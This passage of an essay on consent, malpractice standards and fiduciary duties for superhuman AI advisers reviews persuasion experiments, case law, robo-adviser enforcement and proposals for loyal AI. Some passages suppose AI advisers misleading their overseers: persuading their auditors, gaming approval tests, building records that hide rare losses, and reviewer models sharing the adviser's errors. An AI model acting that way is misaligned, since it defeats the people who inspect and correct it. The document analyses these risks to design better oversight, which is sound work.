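| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions and had good reason to try hard. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results.

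The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. But the limit changed length, speed and content together, so the experiment does not prove that the number of claims made the difference.

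Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt they had been lied to. The feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as closely with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A client may therefore feel well informed when she is not, so her impression is poor evidence that she gave informed consent.

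A regulator could limit the length and speed of an AI adviser's messages when the adviser asks for consent, and an examiner could check the limit without understanding the advice. But an AI system with such limits still persuaded people as well as coached champions did, and the limit would also slow down useful explanations.

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

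When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But a client who signed away her pension at the end of the conversation could not reverse that when the effect wore off. For such decisions, a waiting period before the signature takes effect would give some of the influence time to fade.

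These results do not show how well an AI can sell a pension transfer or an operation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about politics or a small donation, and nobody stood to lose savings. No experienced salespeople took part. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on behaviour. Knowing more about the topic gave people only limited protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

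The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closer to a consumer's decision. Of the people who had read the warning and seen the "Sponsored" labels, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book. By most legal tests, they had consented to the promotion, because they knew about it and were free to pick another book. But only a fifth of the books were sponsored, so most of those who chose one would probably have chosen differently if the chatbot had not promoted any.

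People also miss some forms of steering. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily noticed sales agendas and invasions of privacy but often accepted flattery and politeness as normal behaviour, especially if they relied on AI and doubted their own judgement. The study was small and used invented scenarios, but the finding is relevant here because people who doubt their own judgement are the most likely to want an adviser.

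### Reasons the adviser does not control

These findings suggest that a client's consent protects her only if she could have refused for reasons the adviser did not control, a condition that disclosure rules leave out.

A client's consent protects her only if she is more likely to refuse a bad deal than a good one. If everything she knows about a deal comes from her adviser, her answer depends on what he chose to tell her, and a persuasive enough adviser can get her to agree to any deal, good or bad. Her consent then gives her no protection beyond his loyalty, and if he is disloyal, she has no protection.

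In the English case *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a widow had given property to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon held that even if she knew what she was doing, the court had to ask how she had come to want to do it. Later courts have treated independent advice as one of the best ways to show that a person in her position made up her own mind.

An independent source can help even if it is less accurate than the adviser could be. Suppose the 60 clients who passed the screening test each also get a check from someone else, which is right four times out of five and whose mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. The check approves 24 of the 30 clients whom the product suits and only 6 of the 30 others. If only the approved clients buy, they gain 18,000 dollars in total instead of nothing. The adviser could redesign his test to exploit the check's mistakes, but he could not reduce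 the clients' total gain below 10,000 dollars, because all 100 clients could together earn that much by ignoring him and following the check.

A client does not need an expert to give her a reason to refuse. She might hate being in debt, or see the same index fund elsewhere for a tenth of the fee. But she must still have that reason when she decides, and the adviser may be able to talk her out of her dislike of debt.

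Influence alone does not invalidate consent, because people get nearly all their reasons from others. A client who learns from a good adviser why shares suit a long-term investor is still free to refuse, and the condition would ask too much if it excluded her consent for that reason. The test is whether the adviser could have obtained the same consent to a bad deal. He probably could not if she was able to check what he taught her against a textbook or another firm's website, but if she could check nothing, only his good intentions protected her.

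In some markets, a few well-informed clients can protect the rest, provided the adviser cannot tell them apart. If one client in five would spot an overpriced fund and leave, an adviser who doesn't know which ones may have to offer everybody a fair price. The Athens taxi drivers could tell their passengers apart, and they took longer routes with those who seemed not to know the way. A superhuman adviser could predict which clients would check and treat only those clients well.

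The condition applies only when consent is meant to protect the client. A client may also have a right to make her own decisions, including bad ones, and a rule that ignored her wishes whenever she lacked independent information would take that right away from the clients who know least. Her consent can therefore still authorise a transaction, but it should not excuse the adviser from his duties or count as evidence that he met them.

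### Surgery and the institutions that vouch for it

The strongest reply to this argument is that consent to surgery usually counts, even though hardly any patient can judge whether an operation is necessary or whether the surgeon is good at it. The surgeon supplies most of what the patient knows, but she can also rely on institutions that vouch for him. A licensing board has checked his training, a hospital has given him permission to operate, and researchers have tested the operation on other patients. She does not need to understand the operation if she has good reason to think they would have stopped a dangerous one.

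This is a good reply, but it is consistent with the condition. The patient has grounds for accepting or refusing the operation that the surgeon does not control, because someone else tested it and someone else can take away his licence. If the surgeon ran the licensing board and wrote the research himself, her consent would protect her much less.

The British steelworkers' advisers also had institutional backing, because the regulator had authorised their firms, yet nearly half of the advice was unsuitable. Authorisation gave the steelworkers a reason to trust their advisers without the protection that would have justified that trust.

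An institution that vouches for an AI adviser therefore has to learn about it from sources other than the adviser and its developer. A developer that designs the approval tests and reports the results could mislead the institution without saying anything false, just as the adviser with the screening test could sell to twice as many clients as he should. Inspectors who ask the system to justify its own advice would be no better able to judge it than clients are. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them. It would be safer for inspectors to choose their own test cases and to compare outcomes for clients who used the system with outcomes for similar clients who did not.

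The institution must also say what it has checked. A hospital's approval of a heart surgeon is no evidence that he can operate on a knee. Similarly, a certificate that nobody pays an AI adviser for its recommendations is no evidence that they are good. A client could validly rely on it when considering a conflict of interest, but not when deciding whether to leave her pension scheme.

Finally, the institution must be able to withdraw a system from use, and willing to do so even when the system is popular. If it would approve any system, its approval gives clients no information about the system.

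## Judging care when no human peer can assess the advice

An institution certifying an AI adviser and a court hearing an injured client's claim both have to decide whether the AI's advice is good. Reg BI's care obligation raises the same question about brokers. Courts have faced this question most often in medicine, where they have usually relied on what other physicians say.

### Professional custom

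In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at an English hospital without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions badly injured him. Physicians at the time disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. Under this test a patient can lose even if most physicians would have treated her differently, as long as a responsible minority would have done the same as her doctor.

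In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. A judge can therefore reject an outdated custom, but Parklane Plowden's *Bolitho Arguments* explains that judges rarely do. It adds that they usually need cogent expert evidence before calling a view of medical risks illogical. So a judge who rejects one group of experts generally depends on another.

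American courts have been readier to overrule custom outside medicine. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court considered tugs that had no working radio to receive storm warnings on the Atlantic coast in 1928. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that this was no excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. In a later case, he compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

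$$B < PL$$

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington applied similar reasoning to physicians. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects about one in 25,000 people of that age. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight, and the court held that her ophthalmologists should have tested her because the test was cheap and harmless. If the test cost $5 and always prevented a loss of sight worth $1 million, its expected benefit would be $40 per patient, so leaving it out would be negligent.

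A judge can do this calculation without being a physician, but someone has to supply the probability and the loss. In the case of glaucoma, ophthalmologists knew how common the disease was. If a superhuman adviser recommends a treatment that only it understands, it may be the only source for both figures.

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) reports that no other court followed *Helling* directly. But by 2009 almost half of US states had replaced medical custom with a standard of reasonable care. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence state courts, approved its first restatement on medical malpractice in May 2024. Under Section 5, as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), a physician is judged by what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" who work in comparable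 conditions. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that custom informs this standard but does not determine it, and that a court may find a customary practice inadequate. The restatement does not itself change any state's law.

The restatement makes it easier to defend a physician who abandons an outdated practice on good evidence. But it still measures him against "similar medical providers", and a superhuman adviser has no similar peers.

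### What the patient must be told

Many courts have stopped deferring to the medical profession on what a physician must disclose. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the case of a young man who was paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon had not mentioned a risk of paralysis of about 1 per cent. The court held that a physician must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, whatever other physicians usually disclose.

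The UK followed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies, and her baby's shoulders had a 9 to 10 per cent risk of getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

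The Court reasoned that medical training does not determine how much a doctor tells patients. Two doctors may agree about a risk and differ only in how far they respect a patient's right to decide. The Court also rejected the idea that a patient must ask about risks, because those who know least about them are least able to ask. A doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature.

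A judge could apply much of this to a superhuman adviser, since deciding whether a mother would want to know about a 10 per cent risk takes no medical skill. But experts still have to establish that the risk is 10 per cent.

The profession also decides which alternatives the patient hears about. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who died from fluid around his heart argued that his cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug. She had thought it inappropriate because he told her he had no pain, and experts disagreed about whether it would have helped. The UK Supreme Court held that the *Bolam* test, as qualified by *Bolitho*, determines which treatments are reasonable, according to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023). The doctor must tell the patient about all the reasonable treatments, not just the one she prefers. If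 an AI system found a better treatment that no responsible body of physicians yet accepted, a doctor would have no duty under *McCulloch* to mention it.

### The prudent expert in pension law

US pension law sets a similar standard for managing money. Under ERISA, the federal law on workplace pensions, a fiduciary must act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of a prudent person "familiar with such matters". Lawyers call this the prudent-expert test, since good faith does not excuse an amateur. Courts mainly examine how the fiduciary investigated an investment when he chose it, because the outcome does not reliably show how careful he was.

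A fiduciary who lacks the necessary expertise must get advice, but he cannot simply adopt it. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a federal appeals court considered fiduciaries who had relied on an accounting firm's valuation when they sold a plan's shares. It held that a fiduciary who relies on an expert must

1. investigate the expert's qualifications,
2. give the expert complete and accurate information, and
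3. make certain that relying on the advice is reasonably justified.

A pension fiduciary who used a superhuman adviser could study its test results and check the data he gave it. He would also have to justify relying on its advice, which normally means reading the advice and questioning its assumptions, as a competent outsider can with a valuation of shares. If he could not follow the advice, he would have to justify his reliance by the adviser's record alone.

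### Two ways that custom fails

Suppose the standard dose of a drug harms eight patients in 100, while an unusual dose recommended by an AI system harms five. A physician who follows the system spares three patients in every 100. But the five who are harmed can call experts to testify that no responsible physician would have given that dose, while the eight harmed by the standard dose would have no case. *Bolitho* offers little protection to the physician who followed the system, because it only removes protection for following illogical customs and does not cover departures from logical ones.

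This problem may fade as physicians adopt better systems. Froomkin and colleagues argue that once an AI system is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, malpractice law will require physicians to use it. A physician who then overrode the system would take a serious legal risk. With earlier technologies, courts soon expected physicians to X-ray suspected fractures, and automated defibrillators became standard about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use.

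Courts can also adopt a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths, cerebral palsy and some other harms. Later studies undermined that claim, but patients kept winning malpractice verdicts based on it.

The second failure would remain even after custom changed. Suppose a superhuman adviser could give advice that harms only one patient in 100 but instead gives advice that harms five, perhaps because it serves a drug company. It still does better than any physician, so anyone comparing it with the profession would find nothing wrong. English law partly anticipates this, because courts hold a defendant with unusual knowledge to what he actually knows, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. But to apply that rule, a witness would have to show what the adviser should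 have recommended given its extra knowledge, which no human witness could do.

### What mock jurors think

Ordinary people may judge physicians less strictly than legal doctrine suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults read about a physician whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, participants showed no similar preference for physicians who rejected the advice and provided standard care.

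In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the problem than if it had missed it too. Telling them how often the system raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

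Both results support Froomkin and colleagues' prediction that physicians will hesitate to overrule a machine. The evidence is limited because participants read short summaries and did not hear a full trial or deliberate together. The radiology cases also involved an AI system that turned out to be right, which makes ignoring it look worse than it may have at the time.

### Comparisons of AI with clinicians

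Microsoft's 2025 study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports one of the widest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between AI and physicians. Both started with a brief description of a case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s diagnostic puzzles, then asked questions and ordered tests. CAFE reports that on 56 cases, Microsoft's system was right about 80 per cent of the time and physicians about 20 per cent. Berz gives the system's best result as 85 per cent.

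The comparison was less fair than it appears from these figures. The 21 physicians were generalists and could not consult the colleagues, books or search engines they would normally use for a difficult case. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the study could not show how often the system would misdiagnose a cold as a rare disease. A language model scored the diagnoses against the published answers.

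*Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, with 20 primary care physicians across 159 scenarios in which actors played the patients. Specialists who did not know which was which rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. All the consultations took place by text chat, which suited the chatbot better than physicians used to seeing their patients.

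OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, tested AI advice in ordinary practice. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. According to physicians who reviewed a sample of the records, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The errors the reviewers noticed may seldom affect recovery, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

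Patients who use a chatbot by themselves may get much less from it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess invented medical cases. When the models received the full description, they identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual sources. Participants often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a better system might ask for the missing details.

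Other kinds of medical AI can fail badly on real patients. Berz cites a 2025 study in which widely used types of hospital prediction model missed up to two thirds of critical injuries.

These studies all needed someone who knew the right answer or could recognise good care. The *New England Journal* cases had published diagnoses, and human physicians rated AMIE and the Nairobi clinics. Researchers could use the same methods to show that a system outperforms physicians on questions physicians can answer, but not to measure its advice on questions no physician can answer.

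### Judging the process

Berz argues that a physician is not obliged to follow a system's advice just because the system outperforms physicians on average. It may not outperform that particular physician, and it may do worse for patients who were rare in its training data. She would impose a duty to follow its advice only if a regulator has approved the system, an expert body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it for that use, and the physician can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

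The first two conditions are sensible, and they leave much of the work to institutions that can run tests a single physician cannot. The third becomes a drawback when the system has more knowledge than the physician. The system's advice is most valuable when it is based on something no physician would notice, but the physician is least likely to find the reasons convincing in those cases.

Physicians can misread even simple results. In Berz's example, 1 per cent of women in a group have breast cancer, and a test detects 90 per cent of cancers but also flags 9 per cent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, about nine with cancer and 89 without it test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of having cancer, but a physician may tell her it is 90 per cent.

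In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues assumed that a diagnostic AI could neither explain its report nor change it in response to an argument. Language models now do both fluently. But Ross and Lo's portfolio tests suggested that a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the advice, so a court that judged a superhuman adviser by its stated reasons would partly be judging how well it writes.

An inspector can still check parts of the process without superior knowledge. She can see whether the system asked about allergies, whether anyone had tested it on patients like this one, which version gave the advice, and whether anyone had instructed it to favour a product. These checks would catch carelessness and some disloyalty, but they would miss a wrong conclusion from a system that had asked every question on the list.

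These methods of judging care all depend on records. Berz explains that English courts may draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep evidence he had a duty to keep. In one case, an employer had never measured the noise its staff worked in, so the court viewed a deaf employee's evidence more favourably. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be long enough to discover a misread scan, but a client may not discover for decades that she received bad pension advice.

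### Judging the outcomes

A court or regulator that cannot follow the advice might look at how clients fared. Some losses are easy to find this way. If a client held an expensive index fund, for example, an examiner can read the published fee and work out what it cost the client. A loss from badly chosen investments is much harder to distinguish from bad luck.

Suppose that bad advice costs a client a fraction $\delta$ of her savings each year, and that her returns vary from year to year with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $T$ years, the uncertainty in her average return, its standard error, is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. A common rule treats a difference as real once it is twice the standard error. The loss reaches that size after

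$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

years, if good and bad years come independently. With a loss of 1 per cent a year and a volatility of 15 per cent, this takes 900 years.

An examiner can shorten the wait by comparing the account with a benchmark, such as an index fund with similar risk, so that general market movements cancel out. If the account's returns differ from the benchmark's with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the loss takes 100 years to show. Even after 100 years, the examiner would miss it about half the time, and an 80 per cent chance of finding it would take about 200 years.

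She can also pool clients. If 100 clients each lose 1 per cent a year and their other gains and losses are unrelated, one year is enough. But clients of the same adviser often hold similar investments, so they do well or badly together. If the correlation between any two clients' deviations from the benchmark is $\rho$, then for $n$ clients

$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

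With a correlation of 0.2, the examiner needs 21 years with 100 clients and still needs 20 with a million. She learns no more than she would from five unrelated clients, however many she adds. This is a particular problem with AI advisers because one system may give millions of people much the same advice, whereas a thousand human advisers would make different mistakes.

An adviser's record can also mislead if losses are rare. A strategy might beat its benchmark by 1 per cent in most years but have a 5 per cent chance each year of losing 30 per cent. It would do worse than the benchmark on average, yet have a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without such a loss. The examiner would then see an excellent record, and a superhuman adviser could seek out such strategies to build one.

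Outcomes are more useful in medicine, where one patient's complications are usually almost independent of another's. If a system's advice raises the rate of complications from 10 to 12 per cent, about 2,000 patients in each of two groups are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. A popular system might advise that many in a day. But some effects of treatment take years to appear, and researchers have to assign patients to the groups at random.

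Froomkin and colleagues describe how data collected without random assignment can mislead an AI. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept them alive. A neural network trained on the hospital records learned that these patients were at low risk of dying, which suggested treating them as outpatients. People who understood pneumonia could see that this conclusion was wrong, but a similar mistake about a treatment that only the AI understood might go unnoticed.

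Comparisons also become harder if everyone follows the same system, a situation Froomkin and colleagues call a diagnostic monoculture. When all patients with certain symptoms get the same treatment, the records contain no evidence about what a different treatment would have done, so an error can persist. They want the law to require meaningful participation by human physicians, even though this would cost more and might sometimes make a patient's care worse. A physician who can no longer judge the advice would add little as a reviewer. Keeping some patients in a randomly chosen comparison group would preserve the evidence better, but it would be hard to justify to them once the AI was clearly superior.

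### AI systems as judges

Another AI system might know enough to review a superhuman adviser's work case by case, without waiting for results. The review is less useful if the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer misses 5 per cent of those errors. Only one case in 400 is then both wrong and approved. If the reviewer instead shares half of the adviser's mistakes, it approves bad advice in about one case in 40, ten times as often.

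Existing models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. These studies used questions with known answers, so they do not show how often superhuman systems would agree on errors that people could not recognise. But the greater similarity among more accurate models suggests that buying a reviewer from a different company would not guarantee an independent opinion.

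An examiner can test a reviewer by inserting errors into good advice and counting how many the reviewer finds. She can also give the reviewer and the adviser cases whose outcomes are known but which neither has seen, and measure how often both make the same mistakes. Both tests cover only errors that people already understand. A reviewer that caught every planted error could still share the adviser's mistaken belief about a drug whose effects no human understood.

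Courts usually let each side call its own expert and have a judge or jury decide, rather than asking one expert to certify another. AI systems can argue before human judges in the same way. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so a judge could often catch a false claim without knowing the whole text.

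This method is promising for disputes that depend on facts a layperson can check, such as whether a patient's record mentions an allergy or whether a fund's past returns include a large loss. It would help less if both debaters shared the error, since neither would point it out, or if the decisive step were a long argument about biochemistry with nothing for the judge to look up. In that case she would have to choose the more convincing system, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments people could hardly tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

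## Placing duties on AI advisers and their makers

A court that cannot tell whether an AI system's advice was good can still decide who is responsible for it. US law already holds firms that run automated investment advisers responsible for the advice those systems give.

### Automated investment advisers and the Schwab case

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, asks a client questions online, uses an algorithm to choose her portfolio and adjusts it over time, often with little human involvement. The SEC (2017) confirmed that robo-advisers, as registered investment advisers, owe their clients the fiduciary duties of the Advisers Act.

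In guidance issued at the same time, SEC staff suggested that a firm tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what the algorithm does, and what its assumptions and limitations are. If another company helped build or run the algorithm, the firm should also explain that company's role and any resulting conflicts, according to the National Law Review. These suggestions suit an algorithm that follows a few fixed rules. A firm can state that such an algorithm assumes a certain return on shares, but nobody could list a large language model's assumptions in the same way.

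The best-known case against a robo-adviser concerned Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Schwab advertised the service as free of advisory and hidden fees, but held part of every portfolio in cash. Its own bank lent out this cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, but its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk.

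Suppose that a robo-adviser keeps a fraction $c$ of a portfolio in cash, which pays the client interest of $i$. If the money would otherwise earn her $r$, and the bank can lend it out at $l$, then each year the client loses and the bank gains

$$c(r - i) \quad \text{and} \quad c(l - i)$$

If 10 per cent of a client's 100,000-dollar portfolio is in cash that pays 0.5 per cent, and she could earn 3 per cent elsewhere, she gives up 250 dollars a year. The bank lends that cash at 3.5 per cent and earns 300 dollars a year before its own costs. The service looks free, but she pays the equivalent of a 0.25 per cent annual fee on the whole portfolio.

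The conflict lay in the design of the portfolios, so an examiner looking for a slanted recommendation or an outside commission would have found neither. But the SEC did not have to work out how much cash the portfolios should hold, because it could compare what Schwab told clients with Schwab's own analyses. It had made a similar comparison between Capital Gains Research Bureau's trades and its newsletters. This kind of check should still work against a superhuman adviser, if the firm has analysed its own design and kept the results.

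Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay 187 million dollars and have an independent consultant review their disclosures and marketing, without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement did not end the practice. In a statement about the settlement, Charles Schwab urged new clients to understand how the company makes money from their cash. In March 2026 the SEC charged an investment adviser with similar failings in some of its automated accounts, including incomplete disclosure about cash, according to Reed Smith's *SEC sets the tone for 2026 regulatory focus on investment managers*.

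Automated advisers can have other conflicts of interest. In *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, Feng, Li and Liu (2025) describe portfolios that favour the firm's own funds, income from routing clients' orders to particular traders, and sign-up questions designed to sell premium services.

### What US regulators say about generative AI

US regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to generative AI. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report, says that FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral. It suggests that brokers keep logs of prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used and when. It also warns that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could harm investors if its developers trained it with a badly designed reward.

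Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, acknowledged in February 2026 that fear of liability was slowing the use of AI but thought the problem "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026)). According to Charltons Quantum, his speech also raised, but did not settle, the question of whether some AI systems that deal with investors would need to register as advisers. Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) reports that SEC examiners are paying more attention to AI in the year to September 2026, but advisers' legal obligations had not changed as of June, according to Law360 (2026).

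This approach covers a registered firm that uses an AI system, even one it bought from someone else. It doesn't cover the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that advises people directly, unless a court decides that the developer is an investment adviser. Several legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed duties that would cover the developer too.

### Information fiduciaries and their shareholders

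In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies should owe their users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Users have to reveal a great deal about themselves, cannot see what the company does with the information, and depend on its good faith. Balkin also wanted to show that regulating these companies could be constitutional. American courts let states restrict what a lawyer does with a client's secrets, despite the lawyer's right to free speech, because of the relationship between them. If online companies had a similar relationship with users, the state could regulate them on similar grounds. This might answer some of the free-speech concerns that the Supreme Court raised in *Lowe*.

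The duties Balkin proposes for online companies are narrower than a doctor's. A company could still make money from users' data and from advertising, but it could not win users' trust and then use the data against them. A chatbot would probably breach such a duty by slanting its answers for a sponsor, but probably not by showing a labelled ad below an honest answer.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea that technology companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company also had to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to serve both shareholders and users, whose interests often conflict. A company funded by advertising earns more when users spend more time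 on its service and reveal more about themselves, so its directors would face this conflict every day.

The objection is legally weak, because directors must pursue profit within the law, which would include a duty to users. Banks with shareholders have long acted as trustees, and Schwab's subsidiaries owed duties to clients while belonging to a listed company. But the Schwab case supports Khan and Pozen's practical point, because the duty did not stop the company from designing portfolios that earned money for its bank. If a company has to breach a duty to stay in business, either the company will fail or the duty will be narrowed until the company complies with it.

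Organizing an AI company as a public benefit corporation does not solve this problem. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's operating company became one in 2025. In Delaware, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They may therefore put users ahead of profit in some decisions, but only shareholders with a large enough stake, not users, can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

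### Proposals for loyal systems

Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed a standard for the product itself in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts users' interests first. They hoped loyal systems would attract customers, leading companies to compete to build them. For that to work, customers must be able to tell loyal systems from disloyal ones. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, only about a fifth of the people whom a chatbot was steering noticed it, so in addition to competition, someone would need to test the systems and publish the results.

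In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman set out a procedure in which the designer works out the system's setting, identifies the people it must serve, and assesses what is in their interest before trying to make the system loyal and careful. Identifying the people served matters most for a bank's assistant, because the bank pays for the system and writes its instructions, while the client relies on its answers. A designer who has to name the client as the person served can no longer measure success by the bank's sales.

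Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a chatbot's human-like manner gives it duties that a hammer does not have, because it seems to understand the user and presents itself as competent to advise her. It must disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse to answer. For example, if the chatbot's owner had taken money from payday lenders, the chatbot would have to disclose this to a user who asked about business loans.

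An adviser's friendly manner is a poor test of whether a client needs protection, though it does invite trust. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than humans, seemingly because they could write more information. A system that produced cold, factual reports could influence a client just as strongly as a friendly one, yet owe her less under Erickson's test.

### Duties on the developer

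*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes the developer's duties in the most detail. A developer controls its assistant's training, memory and persona and can change them at any time. It becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for the user, not through control alone, since employers also have power over their employees. Design alone can amount to such an undertaking. By building an assistant to give advice, the developer presents it as being on the user's side and invites her to rely on it, whatever the terms of service say. The developer of a general-purpose assistant also becomes a fiduciary if the user relies on the assistant for months and trusts it with personal information.

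The developer then owes four duties:

- Loyalty forbids it to put its own interests, such as keeping her subscribed, ahead of hers.
- Care requires it to find out what harm its system does. A user who reads one conversation at a time may not notice that months of agreement have distorted her judgement, but the developer can see such patterns across many users.
- Candour requires it to disclose important facts at the start and important changes before they take effect.
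- Good faith limits the purposes for which it may revise a system that people already rely on.

Like the Supreme Court in *Capital Gains*, Lange does not make a breach of loyalty depend on harm, but Lange goes further than American law on conflicts. Lange would require a developer to eliminate a conflict if it can, to keep the conflict from affecting its judgement if it cannot, and to stop the activity if neither is possible. The developer cannot rely on the client's consent instead. This suits a superhuman adviser better than the SEC's approach does, because the adviser could influence that consent.

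When several companies are involved, Lange also gives each the duties that match what it controls. A developer would answer for the training objectives it chose, and a broker would answer for the instructions it wrote for the assistant and the products it selected. This divides blame sensibly between the companies, but a client might be unable to show which of them caused her loss. She would be better protected if she could claim the whole loss from the firm that offered her the adviser, which could then recover the developer's share. The firm would also have a reason to demand information about training before it bought a system.

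Current physician law can place a duty on the professional alone. In *Moore*, the physician had to disclose his financial interests, but the companies that financed the research did not need the patient's consent. If an AI system replaced the physician, a duty placed only on the physician would no longer apply to anyone.

The weakest part of the proposal is enforcement. Lange describes the internal institutions a developer should have, such as separate teams for engagement and for design, but does not address individual legal remedies. Lange also does not settle who owes the duties when a user downloads a model and runs it on her own computer.

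### Whether a duty needs someone who can suffer

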